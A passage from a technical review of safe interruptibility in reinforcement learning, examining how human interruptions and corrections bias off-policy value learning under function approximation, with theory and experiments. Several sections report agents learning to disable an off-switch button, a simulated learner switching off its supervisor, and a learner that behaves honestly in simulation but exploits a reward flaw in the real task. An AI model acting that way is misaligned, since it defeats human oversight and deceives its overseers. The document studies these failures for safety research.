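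Even the second robot produced more than half of its data, which was enough in the tandem study to close the gap between the passive and active agents. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and store their own experience, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. The gap became much smaller when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

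Later replications confirm the basic effect but differ on its size. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on 55 Atari games. The agents in each pair shared one store of experience, but one played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent with 10% still did significantly worse, although the gap narrowed when they increased its share. In groups of ten agents that each played a tenth of the episodes, most did worse than an agent trained alone, and drawing at least half of each agent's training batches from its own experience did not help.

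In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience from that model. Passive agents did worse than active ones in many of the 31 tasks. In a small maze, the active agent's data covered the places on its final route a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two kinds of passive agent. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of self-correction: the policy learns to exploit errors in the model, which then lead it into unfamiliar states.

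| Study | The learner's own experience | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrovski and colleagues | 10–20% of the training mixture | Gap much smaller |
| Ostrovski and colleagues | 50% of the training mixture | Gap gone |
| Lin and colleagues | 10% of the episodes | Still clearly worse |
| Lin and colleagues | 10% of the episodes, at least 50% of the training batches | No improvement |
| Chen and colleagues | 10%, added at regular intervals | Performance restored |
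| Chen and colleagues | About 6% on average, added when the agent met unfamiliar states | Performance similar |

The percentages in the first and third rows measure different things, so the rows don't contradict each other. In the tandem study, the passive agent filled its own store, so it had plenty of experience but used less of it in each update. In the shared-store experiment, it had little experience of its own. This probably explains part of the difference, and it fits the finding that using the same small amount more often does not help. An agent therefore needs to have tried enough things itself.

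Chen and colleagues' last result is encouraging for interrupted agents because it suggests that a small amount of experience in the right places can help as much as a larger amount spread evenly. They also found that data from deliberate exploration reduced the problem, while data from the late, expert phase of training alone made it worse. The gap did not appear in every case. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, for example, the passive agent already did well without any data of its own.

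#### Where the missing data are

The average share of actions that an agent chooses can hide the problem that an interruption scheme causes. Suppose an agent spends 5% of its time in states where someone always asks for an interruption, and θ is 0.99. The agent then chooses about 95% of its actions overall, far more than any passive agent in the table, but only 1% in the interrupted states, where it is almost passive.

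The shared parameters that cause the error also let experience elsewhere correct it. If there is a second ramp without a supervisor, and u applies to both, the robot will try speed 3 there, drop its load and learn the right value for both ramps. A table could not do this. But the correction works only if the two ramps are alike. If speed 3 is safe on the unsupervised ramp, the robot will become even more confident about using it on the supervised one.

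An agent that nobody interrupts also makes extrapolation errors. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MAD-TD* with a simulated dog that learns to walk. They set aside a small share of the agent's experience, reset the simulator to the states in it, and executed the actions that the current policy would choose. The value estimates were considerably worse for these actions than for the recorded ones, even though the agent collected its own data and used standard protections against overestimation. The overestimates grew when the agent made more updates per step of experience. New data kept them from diverging permanently, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

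An interrupted agent would therefore have some of this error even without the interruptions. Applying the same test separately to actions that people block and actions that they allow would show how much error the interruptions add. Voelcker and colleagues also stabilised learning with a small amount of relevant data, by replacing 5% of each batch with simulated steps in which the agent took its current preferred action.

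### What people remove when they intervene

On the ramp, the supervisor blocks an action before the robot can execute it, but people often step in later than that. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the ratio between the value of the robot's action and the value of the best available action, and found that it was nearly the same in states where people intervened and in states where they did not. People intervened after a lack of progress over the preceding steps, once the robot was stuck.

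The data then include the action that causes the trouble, so part of the self-correction still works. But they don't include the robot's own attempt to get out of trouble. The target for the first mistake includes the estimated value of what the robot would do next, and the takeover prevents the robot from testing that estimate.

Liu and colleagues describe what happens when a robot makes a mistake and a person takes over and completes the task. The reward for success passes back through the mistaken steps and makes their values too high. To correct this, they lower the targets for those steps and also train the policy directly on the human corrections. Together, these changes raised the average success rate from 58% to 82.5%.

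Some of the credit they remove may be deserved. If the robot could recover as well as the person did, the mistake would only cause a delay, and a high value would be right. The value is too high when the network generalizes from the success of the person's action to the different action the robot would have taken in the same state. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human corrections were worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of people, and often used a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned.

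In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) advise against repeated long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because these lead to overestimated values and can make training unstable. Their advice comes from experience with a robot that people could take over at any time, not from a controlled comparison.

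Their robots nevertheless learned to assemble circuit boards and furniture with near-perfect success, most of them within two and a half hours. The supervisors intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, so the robot increasingly tested its own values. Orseau and Armstrong's θ instead increases over time. If people also press the button less often as the agent improves, the agent can still correct itself in the states where they stop pressing it. If they keep pressing it in the same states, the agent loses the chance to correct itself there just as its policy is supposed to become reliable.

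## Would a large enough network make interruptions harmless?

In the yard example, interruptions distorted the values because a single parameter had to fit two cells with different rewards. If a network is large enough to represent the right value of every action in every state, its fixed point doesn't depend on which states supply most of the updates. But with limited data, the learner may not reach that fixed point.

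### A fixed point that does not depend on the data

Suppose that the target policy's values are realizable, which means that some parameters w\* give exactly the right estimate for every state-action pair. Each of these estimates then equals its own average target, so the error is zero at every pair and the fixed-point condition holds whatever the weights:

ΦᵀD( r + γP_πΦw\* − Φw\* ) = ΦᵀD·0 = 0.

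So w\* is a fixed point for every D. If the matrix ΦᵀD(Φ − γP_πΦ) is invertible, the equation has only one solution, which must be w\*. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) starts from this argument. Interruptions change only D, so they can't move the fixed point unless they make the matrix singular.

In the yard example, adding a second parameter for carrying would be enough to make the estimates settle at 8 in cell A and 2 in cell B for any θ below 1. The correct values also remain a solution for every d when Q-learning's target includes the maximum, although they are not the only solution in Mehta and Meyn's construction.

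Yet the networks that Santos and colleagues trained were large enough in this sense, and the data still affected how good their policies were, so realizability evidently doesn't remove the effect of the data.

### Reaching the right answer with limited data

One omission is stability. In the example with estimates w and 2w, w = 0 is exactly right, but at γ = 0.9 the learner moves away from it once θ exceeds 1/3. A linear learner can avoid this by solving for w directly instead of approaching it step by step. LSTDQ, which Amortila and colleagues analyse, does this by estimating both sides of the fixed-point equation from the data. No such formula exists for a neural network, and interruptions can make even LSTDQ's answer very inaccurate.

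In an invented example, a robot drives down a corridor into a yard and does a job there, ending the episode. The average reward is 0 for driving and 2 for the job, each with a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1.8 for driving and 2 for the job. The learner estimates them as 0.9w and w, so both estimates are exact at w = 2. The target policy always does the job, but in the yard a human makes the robot stop instead with probability θ. Stopping has its own parameter.

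After a drive, the estimate is 0.9w and the target is the reward plus 0.9w. The difference is just the reward, which is noise, so drives contain no information about w. Their noise still enters the equation, and the solution is

w = (average reward for a job) + 0.9 × (sum of the rewards for driving) / (number of completed jobs).

Over 10,000 trips, the driving rewards typically sum to about +100 or −100. Without interruptions, the learner divides this sum by 10,000 jobs, so it has little effect. At θ = 0.99, the robot completes only 100 jobs, and the noise from driving shifts w by about 0.9. A table keeps this noise out of the estimate for the job.

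| θ | Completed jobs in 10,000 trips | Typical error in the job's value, table | Typical error, shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.32 | 9.0 |

At θ = 0.99, interruptions make the table's error ten times as large, so the table needs 100 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. They make the shared parameter's error 67 times as large, so it needs about 4,500 times as much data. Amortila and colleagues derive a general measure of how much data LSTDQ needs, and in this example that measure grows by the same factor.

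A rising θ can prevent convergence altogether. Under the first of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with θ = 1 − 1/√n on the n-th trip, the robot completes about 2√n jobs in n trips. The driving rewards typically sum to about √n, so they contribute about 0.9 × √n / (2√n) = 0.45 to the error, no matter how long the robot trains. The table's error falls to 0.02 after a million trips and keeps falling. So a schedule slow enough for a table is too fast for this learner, even though its approximator is exactly right. The second schedule, in which 1 − θ falls only as 1/log t, is slow enough for both.

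At θ = 1 the robot completes no jobs, the matrix is singular, and every w fits the data equally well. The ramp example had the same defect, since nothing in its log determined the extra parameter for speed 3. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, prove that this kind of failure can occur with only two states and a single feature, at any discount factor and with any amount of data.

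### How interruptions thin out the data

The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, C. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) defines it by taking, for each state-action pair, the highest probability that any policy could have of being at that pair at any given step, and dividing it by the pair's frequency in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If some policy has a 10% chance of being at a pair at some step, and the pair makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10.

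Interruptions raise C for the same reason they slowed tabular Q-learning. If the interruption policy never takes a certain action, only a fraction 1 − θ of the agent's attempts to take it succeed. As long as the agent reaches the state as often as before, the ratio for that state-action pair rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ), which is 10 at θ = 0.9 and grows without bound as θ approaches 1.

The effect compounds along a path. If the agent must get past three such states in a row, only (1 − θ)³ of its attempts reach the end, and at θ = 0.9 the ratio there is a thousand times as large as without interruptions. An interruption policy that sometimes takes the action itself keeps the ratio bounded, but a human who wants the robot to stop can't use such a policy. If the policy picks at random among four actions, the ratio rises at most fourfold, even at θ = 1.

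A fixed set of data may need to cover only the best policy. The coefficient then compares that policy's frequencies, and no other policy's, with those in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, in the tabular case, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to this smaller coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy, which for a log recorded at θ = 1 always gives way to the interruption.

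### Why representing the right values is not enough

With good coverage, the objection is nearly right, but it depends on a stronger condition than realizability, called Bellman completeness. An approximator meets this condition if, for any function it can represent, it can also represent the function obtained by replacing each estimate with the exact average target computed from the original function.

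The learner in the corridor lacks this property. At w = 1, it estimates 0.9 for driving and 1 for the job, while the average targets are 0.9 and 2. Matching the driving target requires w = 1 and matching the job target requires w = 2, so the learner cannot represent the intermediate steps toward the right values, even though it can represent the right values themselves.

Chen and Jiang prove that with completeness, fitted Q-iteration finds a good policy from a number of samples of the order of

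C·ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε²·(1 − γ)⁴ ),

where |F| is the number of functions the approximator can represent, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and ε is the allowed shortfall as a fraction of the highest possible value. Under this bound, interruptions matter only through C. A hundredfold increase in C raises the requirement by a factor of 100, as it did for the table in the corridor.

A bigger network does not necessarily solve the problem. Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a class never breaks realizability but can break completeness, because the class must also contain the updated version of each new function. Completeness is certain only when the class contains every possible function. Such a class is equivalent to a table, and ln|F| then grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, so the learner gains nothing from similarities between states. *PAC Guarantees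 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that completeness is rarely verifiable in advance for a given approximator and environment, so designers have little guidance when they use a smaller class.

#### An error that doubles at every step

Without completeness, a learner can need an impractical amount of data even when its features represent the values exactly. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that the values of every policy, not just the target policy, are exactly linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. An algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

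With d = 8 and H = 20, the environment has 20 levels, each with four ordinary states and one special state. The special state's features make its value always twice that of an ordinary state when the agent takes the first of its two actions. This action leads from any state to the special state one level down, so values double with each level back from the end. The episode starts in the special state at the top. The rewards at the end of the ordinary path are +1 or −1, and their average is either 0 or 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The starting state is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

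The data contain actions only from ordinary states. To tell the two cases apart from these data, the learner has to detect an average reward of one millionth when each reward is +1 or −1. This takes about 4²⁰, or a trillion, samples, even though the environment has only 100 states. A single visit to the special state at the top would be enough, because the reward there is 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other.

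An interrupted agent could produce similar gaps if a shutdown ended the log whenever the agent reached certain states. If the log instead recorded the forced action and its reward, this example would become easy, since all actions in a special state earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for data from one fixed policy, though they assume a weaker form of realizability.

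#### Hard problems with good coverage

In that example, C is infinite because the special states are missing from the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good coverage doesn't remove the difficulty. Even when C is at most 16 and the class contains only two functions, one of which gives the exact values of every policy, the amount of data needed can still grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

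The environment offers two actions. The first leads to a known reward, and the second leads to a state in a hidden "planted" subset of many intermediate states. A planted state gives a reward of 1 with probability α and otherwise 0. The learner has to find out whether α is 1/4, in which case the first action is better, or 1/2, in which case the second is. The data sample all intermediate states equally, including the unplanted ones, which no policy can reach. Half of the states are planted if α is 1/4 and a quarter if α is 1/2, so one sample in eight gives a reward of 1 in either case. The probabilities of the other outcomes match too. Planted and unplanted states have equal values, so the learner can't use values to tell them apart. It has to see the same state several times, which is unlikely when there are many states.

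This bound doesn't apply directly to interruptions that force the agent's actions, because the agent's log then contains only states that some policy can reach. The bound becomes relevant if people pick up a robot and put it down in places it could never have driven to.

Foster and colleagues prove a second bound for data that come from actual policies. The number of samples must be at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where S is the number of states. Because the exponent divides C by 32, the second quantity is only about 9 at C = 100, but it reaches about 2.5 billion at C = 1,000.

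Data from an interrupted agent usually have more structure, since they consist of whole episodes. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this doesn't help in the worst case. Even with complete episodes from a single behaviour policy, two actions, realizable values, and a coefficient C that grows only as a power of the episode's length, estimating the value of another policy can still take a number of samples that grows exponentially with that length. If the approximator gives two states the same values, the learner can't determine whether they lead to the same places, and in a large environment it rarely sees either of them twice. It can do no better than merge them. The number of samples it needs then depends on coverage in the merged environment, which can be exponentially worse than in the real one.

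#### When people interrupt only the bad actions

A competent supervisor might leave good behaviour alone and block the rest. The data would then cover the best policy well and other policies badly. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that such coverage can be insufficient even when both realizability and completeness hold.

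In the paper's construction, the first choice leads to one of two final states, both worth 1 to an agent that acts optimally. In one state, the data show which action earns the reward, while in the other, the data contain only an action that doesn't earn it. A sensible agent would go to the first state, but it can't easily learn which choice leads there. The only direct clue is a difference Δ in the immediate reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples to detect. The learner can narrow the value function down to four candidates and still not know which policy is safe to use. The paper also proves that completeness is sufficient in this setting when there is a clear gap in value between the best action and the others.

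All these lower bounds come from environments designed to be hard. They rule out any general guarantee based on network size, but they don't imply that a given robot will fail. There is also no simple test for the hard cases. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), no single known condition covers every case in which efficient learning is possible.

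### Learners that collect their own data

Unlike the learners in these theorems, an interrupted agent keeps acting. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can help. It defines an environment's coverability as the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in it. Such a distribution only has to be possible, and the agent doesn't need to have data from it or know what it looks like.

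Coverability can be low even when there are very many states. Each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, taken at the step where that sum is largest. If a robot's camera images all come from 50 underlying situations and the robot has four actions, coverability is at most 200, however many different images there are.

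Xie and colleagues analyse an algorithm called GOLF, which keeps every value function consistent with the data so far, selects the one that predicts the most reward, and acts greedily on it for an episode. If the prediction was too high, the new data tend to rule that function out. If completeness holds, the total reward that GOLF forgoes over T episodes grows no faster than the square root of the product of T and the coverability, ignoring logarithmic factors and the length of an episode. The average reward forgone per episode therefore tends to zero.

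This guarantee requires the agent to execute the policy it selects. If people always block the action whose value a function overestimates, the data never rule that function out, and GOLF can keep selecting it, as the robot on the ramp kept choosing speed 3. For θ below 1, the proof can be adapted. If each episode passes through at most k states where people interrupt, any sequence of events is at least (1 − θ)^k times as likely as it would be under the agent's own policy without interruptions. The adapted proof therefore needs at most 1/(1 − θ)^k times as many episodes, or ten times as many for one such state at θ = 0.9. With completeness, low coverability and this kind of exploration, a fixed θ below 1 slows learning but doesn't change its result.

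Deep Q-learners such as DQN don't explore in this way, and completeness remains a strong assumption. Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability could replace it. They showed that low coverability can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that there are data covering only the best policy. That assumption is enough for some learners trained on fixed data, but not for a learner that has to collect its own data.

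In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) do without completeness by giving the agent a simulator that it can reset to any state it has already visited. The agent can try the same action in the same state many times and average the outcomes, so it doesn't need a second function to estimate the average target. Realizability and low coverability are then enough, though the algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. A faster version needs stronger assumptions.

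A simulator would also make many interruptions unnecessary during training. The designer could reset the agent to the moment before a human stepped in and let it continue, since a simulated load that falls off a ramp does no damage. But the values the agent learns this way would depend on the accuracy of the simulator's predictions, which the designer can't check against real data in states where people always intervene.

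## What have experiments with interrupted learners found?

A deep Q-learner with an off switch behaved as the tabular theorem predicts, but the grid was so small that its network could work almost like a table. An experiment on balancing a pole on a cart used a more limited approximator and found a shift in behaviour, but the shift has other possible explanations. In robotics, people routinely override off-policy learners, and their corrections often help.

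### An off switch in a corridor

Leike and colleagues built a small warehouse grid in which an agent must walk from a start cell to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shortest route leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. In half of the episodes, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent keeps losing a point per step. The agent can disable the tile by taking a detour to step on a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task for a language-model agent, describes a 7 × 8 grid where the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, and the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38.

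An agent that leaves the button alone gets 42 in half of its episodes and −100 in the other half, an average of −29. Pressing the button yields 38 every time, so an agent that maximises reward will press it. A safely interruptible agent should take the direct route, which would earn 4 more points if nobody interrupted it.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep learners on this task: A2C, an on-policy learner that adjusts its policy using the rewards that follow its own actions, and Rainbow, the off-policy DQN variant mentioned earlier. Both used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds. The researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Only A2C learned to press the button.

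Rainbow's result depended on updating the value of the executed action. On the interruption tile, the agent tried to go left, but the interruption made it go up, which left it where it was. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated the value of "up".

They also switched off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, which add up several steps of actual rewards before bootstrapping. If some of those steps are forced, the interruptions affect the target. This effect appeared in another of their environments, where drinking whisky makes most of the agent's later actions random. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as an on-policy learner would. In the corridor, a three-step target for moving onto the tile would be 2 points lower whenever the tile held the agent, or 1 point lower on average, ignoring discounting. That is probably too little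 to make the button attractive, but longer returns would include more forced steps.

The corridor is a mild test of coverage. The grid has 56 cells, including walls, and the button is either pressed or not, so there are at most 112 states and 448 state-action pairs. The network has 10,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, so it doesn't have to compromise between states as the robot in the yard did. Rainbow also started with completely random actions, and the random share fell steadily to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. It therefore took about 455,000 random actions in that period, or about a thousand per state-action pair on average, though they were spread unevenly.

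The interruption probability, θ, also stays at one half, whereas safe interruptibility requires it to approach 1. Near the end of training, Rainbow's memory holds its latest 10,000 steps, which cover about 185 episodes if the agent takes the direct route. The agent passes the tile freely in about half of those episodes, so the data always include many examples of what lies beyond it.

The test is harder in terms of frequency, because an agent on the direct route spends 8 steps in a free episode and 100 in an interrupted one, more than 90 of them on the tile. At least 85% of the late data therefore consist of one forced action in one cell, yet Rainbow still made the right choice. The size of the network may explain this. Prioritised replay may also have helped, because the error for standing still on the tile soon becomes small, and replay then selects those steps less often. Leike and colleagues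 did not test these explanations.

Their result also concerns only behaviour, so an error in Rainbow's values would show up only if it was large enough to reverse a preference worth about 4 points. They discarded the worst runs because A2C was unstable, but they also removed five Rainbow runs, which could have included any rare failures.

### The same corridor with a table

Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch test with four algorithms. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that draws its next action from its own policy did not press the button. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for policies with a high total reward without learning action values, did press it. The paper's main text gives 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but its appendix gives 10 million steps and 10 runs.

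Langlois and Everitt gave the learners a separate number for each combination of position and button, rather than a picture of the grid, so every state had its own table entries. The experiment therefore supports the tabular theorems but does not test function approximation.

Even when values were stored in a table, learning was sensitive to the learning rate. With a rate of 1/N, the algorithms were extremely slow to learn how bad it is to be stuck, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1 for this task. With this rate, the modified Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in individual runs, and on average it became more likely to press the button towards the end. They attribute this to the fixed rate.

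They also added a cell to the grid. The interruption moves the agent into this cell, where it always stays interrupted. The agent can never try another action there, which violates the condition that every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. This does little harm in practice, because the agent learns the value of the direct route from the episodes in which it is not interrupted. The values of the untried actions don't affect its choice unless they start out very high.

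A second experiment shows how ignoring interruptions can reduce a learner's reward. A supervisor simulates the agent's policy before a real task and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. The agent would receive 2 for completing the task honestly, 3 for exploiting the flaw, and −3 for an abort. Q-learning started out behaving honestly and earning about 2 because of how it broke ties, but in all 100 runs it ended up trying to exploit the flaw. The supervisor kept stopping it, so it earned close to −3. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behavior may be preferable despite its low reward, because its attempts make the flaw obvious.

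### Overrides that the learner doesn't record

Automatic safety filters, which replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones, offer more evidence about what to record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes several options. The learner can record the outcome with the action it proposed, with or without a penalty for proposing an unsafe one. It can also record the outcome with the action the filter executed, or learn from both versions. The survey suggests that recording the executed action suits off-policy learning better than on-policy learning.

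If the learner records the actions it proposes, many of them seem to have the same effect, because the filter maps them all to one executed action. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this can stop learning altogether. In one failed run on the pole-balancing task, the filter mapped 55% of the range of possible actions to a single action. The learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the learner could not tell which action was better.

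Recording proposed actions instead of executed ones can also make a dangerous action look good, because the log pairs it with the result of the safe action that replaced it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) therefore trains the final policy on executed actions. It also uses a learning method that never maximises over arbitrary proposed actions, whose values the data may not support. The method addresses the problem on the ramp, where a correct log was not enough.

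Coverage also depends on which action the filter substitutes, so filters that interrupt the agent equally often can produce quite different data. According to the 2022 survey, a filter that picks the nearest safe action makes the agent try the edge of the safe range disproportionately often. A filter that always picks the same emergency action overrepresents that action, while one that picks safe actions at random spreads the data evenly over them.

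### A pole on a cart

Richard Möhn interrupted a learner whose states shared parameters. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, earning 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. In the interrupted version, the episode ends whenever the cart moves more than 1 unit right of centre. The learner's estimates are weighted sums of Fourier features, which are waves over the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. The waves extend over the whole track, so an update on the left also changes the estimates on the right.

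In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn first concluded that interruptions made both learners keep further left. But repeated experiments gave inconsistent results. Across five sets of results, the interrupted learner spent relatively more time on the right than the uninterrupted one in one set for Q-learning and in two for Sarsa. Möhn marked the notebook as outdated and wrote a new one with ten times as much data.

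Each condition in the new notebook includes at least 156 separate training rounds of 200 episodes. The next table gives the cart's average position and, in brackets, its standard deviation. Negative numbers mean positions left of the centre.

| Learner | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.074 (0.485) | −0.160 (0.394) | −0.087 |
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 (0.450) | −0.116 (0.374) | −0.060 |

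Q-learning moved further from the interruptions than Sarsa did, whereas we would expect it to move less if its off-policy target protected it. Both shifts were less than a fifth of the uninterrupted learner's standard deviation.

These figures are weak evidence about function approximation, because the interruptions changed the learning targets. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the agent carries out a different action and the episode continues. Here the episode ended with a reward of 0, so the target for crossing the line included no estimate of future rewards. At the discount factor of 0.999 in Möhn's code for Q-learning, another 400 steps of balancing would be worth about 330 points. A tabular learner would also learn that crossing the line forfeits this reward, so a shift to the left isn't evidence of a problem with shared parameters. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes the same difficulty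 for any learner whose trial ends early, and proposes letting the agent continue in a simulation instead.

The two conditions also differed in that the interrupted learner observed whether an interruption had occurred and had a second set of weights for that case. The code used a discount factor of 0.99 for Sarsa, which makes the two rows of the table hard to compare. Both learners used a λ of 0.9, which carried errors back over many steps and may have let executed actions influence the Q-learner's values.

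For a fairer comparison, Möhn left out everything an uninterrupted cart did after first crossing the line in an episode. This removed time on the far right, where an interrupted cart could never go, but it also removed any time the cart spent on the left after coming back. Möhn was unsure whether this was a good baseline and ended the notebook with "more questions than answers". One was whether the method made the learners look more affected by interruptions than they were. Möhn proposed, among other next steps, switching to another policy instead of ending the episode, with θ rising as exploration declines.

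*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner, called the child, that can switch off its supervisor, the mother, so that nothing interrupts its reward. In many of the versions where the mother stopped the child, it switched her off in all five runs. When she corrected it instead, the probability of switching her off rounded to zero. This fits the idea that an interruption's effect depends on whether it takes away reward or guides behaviour, but the simulation does not isolate the effect of function approximation.

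### When people correct a robot

Robots that learn from human corrections provide the most practical evidence. In HIL-SERL, a system from Luo and colleagues, a person can take over a robot arm at any moment with a 3D mouse. The robot learns off-policy with a neural network, and its learning target uses the next action its own policy would choose. The robot receives a reward only when the task succeeds.

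The system keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects experience during training. Human corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Because every training batch takes half of its data from each store, corrections have more influence than their number would give them. These corrections add examples of useful actions to the data, whereas an off switch usually removes them.

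Luo and colleagues also tested the learner without the corrections, giving it 200 demonstrations to compensate. It inserted a computer's memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, while the corrected learner succeeded every time at both tasks. In a third task, flipping an object in a pan, both versions reached 100%, but interventions were impractical there, so that comparison does not measure the effect of corrections.

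Better coverage is a plausible reason for the improvement. A robot that never completes the task receives no reward to learn from, and a person can guide it through states near success that it would not reach alone. But corrections also add good actions, and the two stores change how often the learner uses the corrections. The comparison does not separate these effects, though it does show that interventions do not always harm off-policy learning with shared parameters.

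In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues show learning curves, help from people eventually fell to zero. They also report that the robot learned faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

#### Where people step in

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, compared HIL-SERL with AGPS, a similar learner that received help from an AI model. AGPS calls the model when the robot's movements differ too much from a set of expert demonstrations, so the robot has to correct small misalignments by itself.

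HIL-SERL and AGPS learned very different values on a task that involved plugging in a USB connector. HIL-SERL's values were high only in a narrow corridor along the direct path that people had demonstrated, and close to zero on either side. When the robot started outside that corridor, it froze under HIL-SERL. Under AGPS, which had learned high values over a broader area, it moved the connector back towards the socket. Of the published comparisons, this one comes closest to testing whether the placement of interventions changes learned values, and it suggests that placement can.

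AGPS reached 100% success after 8 minutes, faster than HIL-SERL, even though the AI model's guidance could never complete the insertion by itself. But AGPS also kept the robot inside a box around the relevant area, which makes exploration easier, and its help came from an AI model rather than a person. Each success rate was based on only ten trials. The difference in values may therefore have several causes besides where the interventions took place.

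*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also reports that the timing of human interventions strongly affected how well HIL-SERL and a related method converged. In difficult states, letting the robot explore within safe limits often worked better than guiding it frequently. The paper recommends giving full demonstrations in the first three to five episodes and intervening earlier if the robot goes badly wrong twice in the same place. These are practical observations, not results from a controlled comparison, and one person supervised all the training.

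Corrections can also introduce unfamiliar states. In *DexHiL* (2026), which trains a robot hand, the training loss had levelled off between 0.002 and 0.008 but rose sharply when the data began to include human corrections. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar states that the policy could not yet handle. The robot improved when training gave these corrections extra weight. The method trains a policy directly and doesn't learn action values off-policy, so the result supports the claim that corrections can add unfamiliar states but doesn't show how they affect Q-learning.

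#### Interventions as part of the reward

Some recent systems deliberately let interventions influence the target. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus for the steps in which a person intervenes, to encourage the robot to explore similar behaviour. With a single set of values, bootstrapping would pass this bonus back to the mistakes that caused the person to step in, and the robot would learn to repeat them. To prevent this, the researchers train a second set of values for the task itself, without the bonus.

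Such systems may learn faster, but they cannot show whether an unchanged target protects a learner. Other studies compare algorithms. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares its method with three others, including HIL-SERL, on five tasks with a real robot arm. It tests the final policies without human help, which is the right condition for judging safe interruptibility, but it compares ways of using human guidance and does not vary where the guidance occurs.

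### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments keeps the network and the targets fixed and changes only where interruptions occur. Such a test could use the yard example, in which cells A and B share one parameter for carrying. A human would force the robot to return on 37.5% of its trips in every condition, and only the place where this happens would differ.

| Forced returns | Learned value of carrying | Learned value of going out | Choice |
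|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.50 | Go out |
| 75% of visits to A | 3.2 | 3.60 | Stay in |
| 75% of visits to B | 6.8 | 6.12 | Go out |
| 37.5% of visits to each cell | 5.0 | 4.50 | Go out |

The last three rows contain the same number of interruptions, but the learned value of going out falls, rises or stays the same. A tabular learner would settle at 5.4 in every row. An experiment with a neural network would need a larger environment where researchers can still calculate the correct values. The network should be small enough that it has to generalise between states.

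The first stage would use those correct values as targets in every condition, so any difference between the learned values would come from the data and how the network fits them. The second stage would use ordinary one-step targets to find out how far bootstrapping spreads the errors. The agent would follow a fixed exploration policy in both stages. It would choose its own actions only in a third stage, where errors in its values could affect the data it collects. Santos and colleagues compared correct and bootstrapped targets in their four-state problem, though without interruptions.

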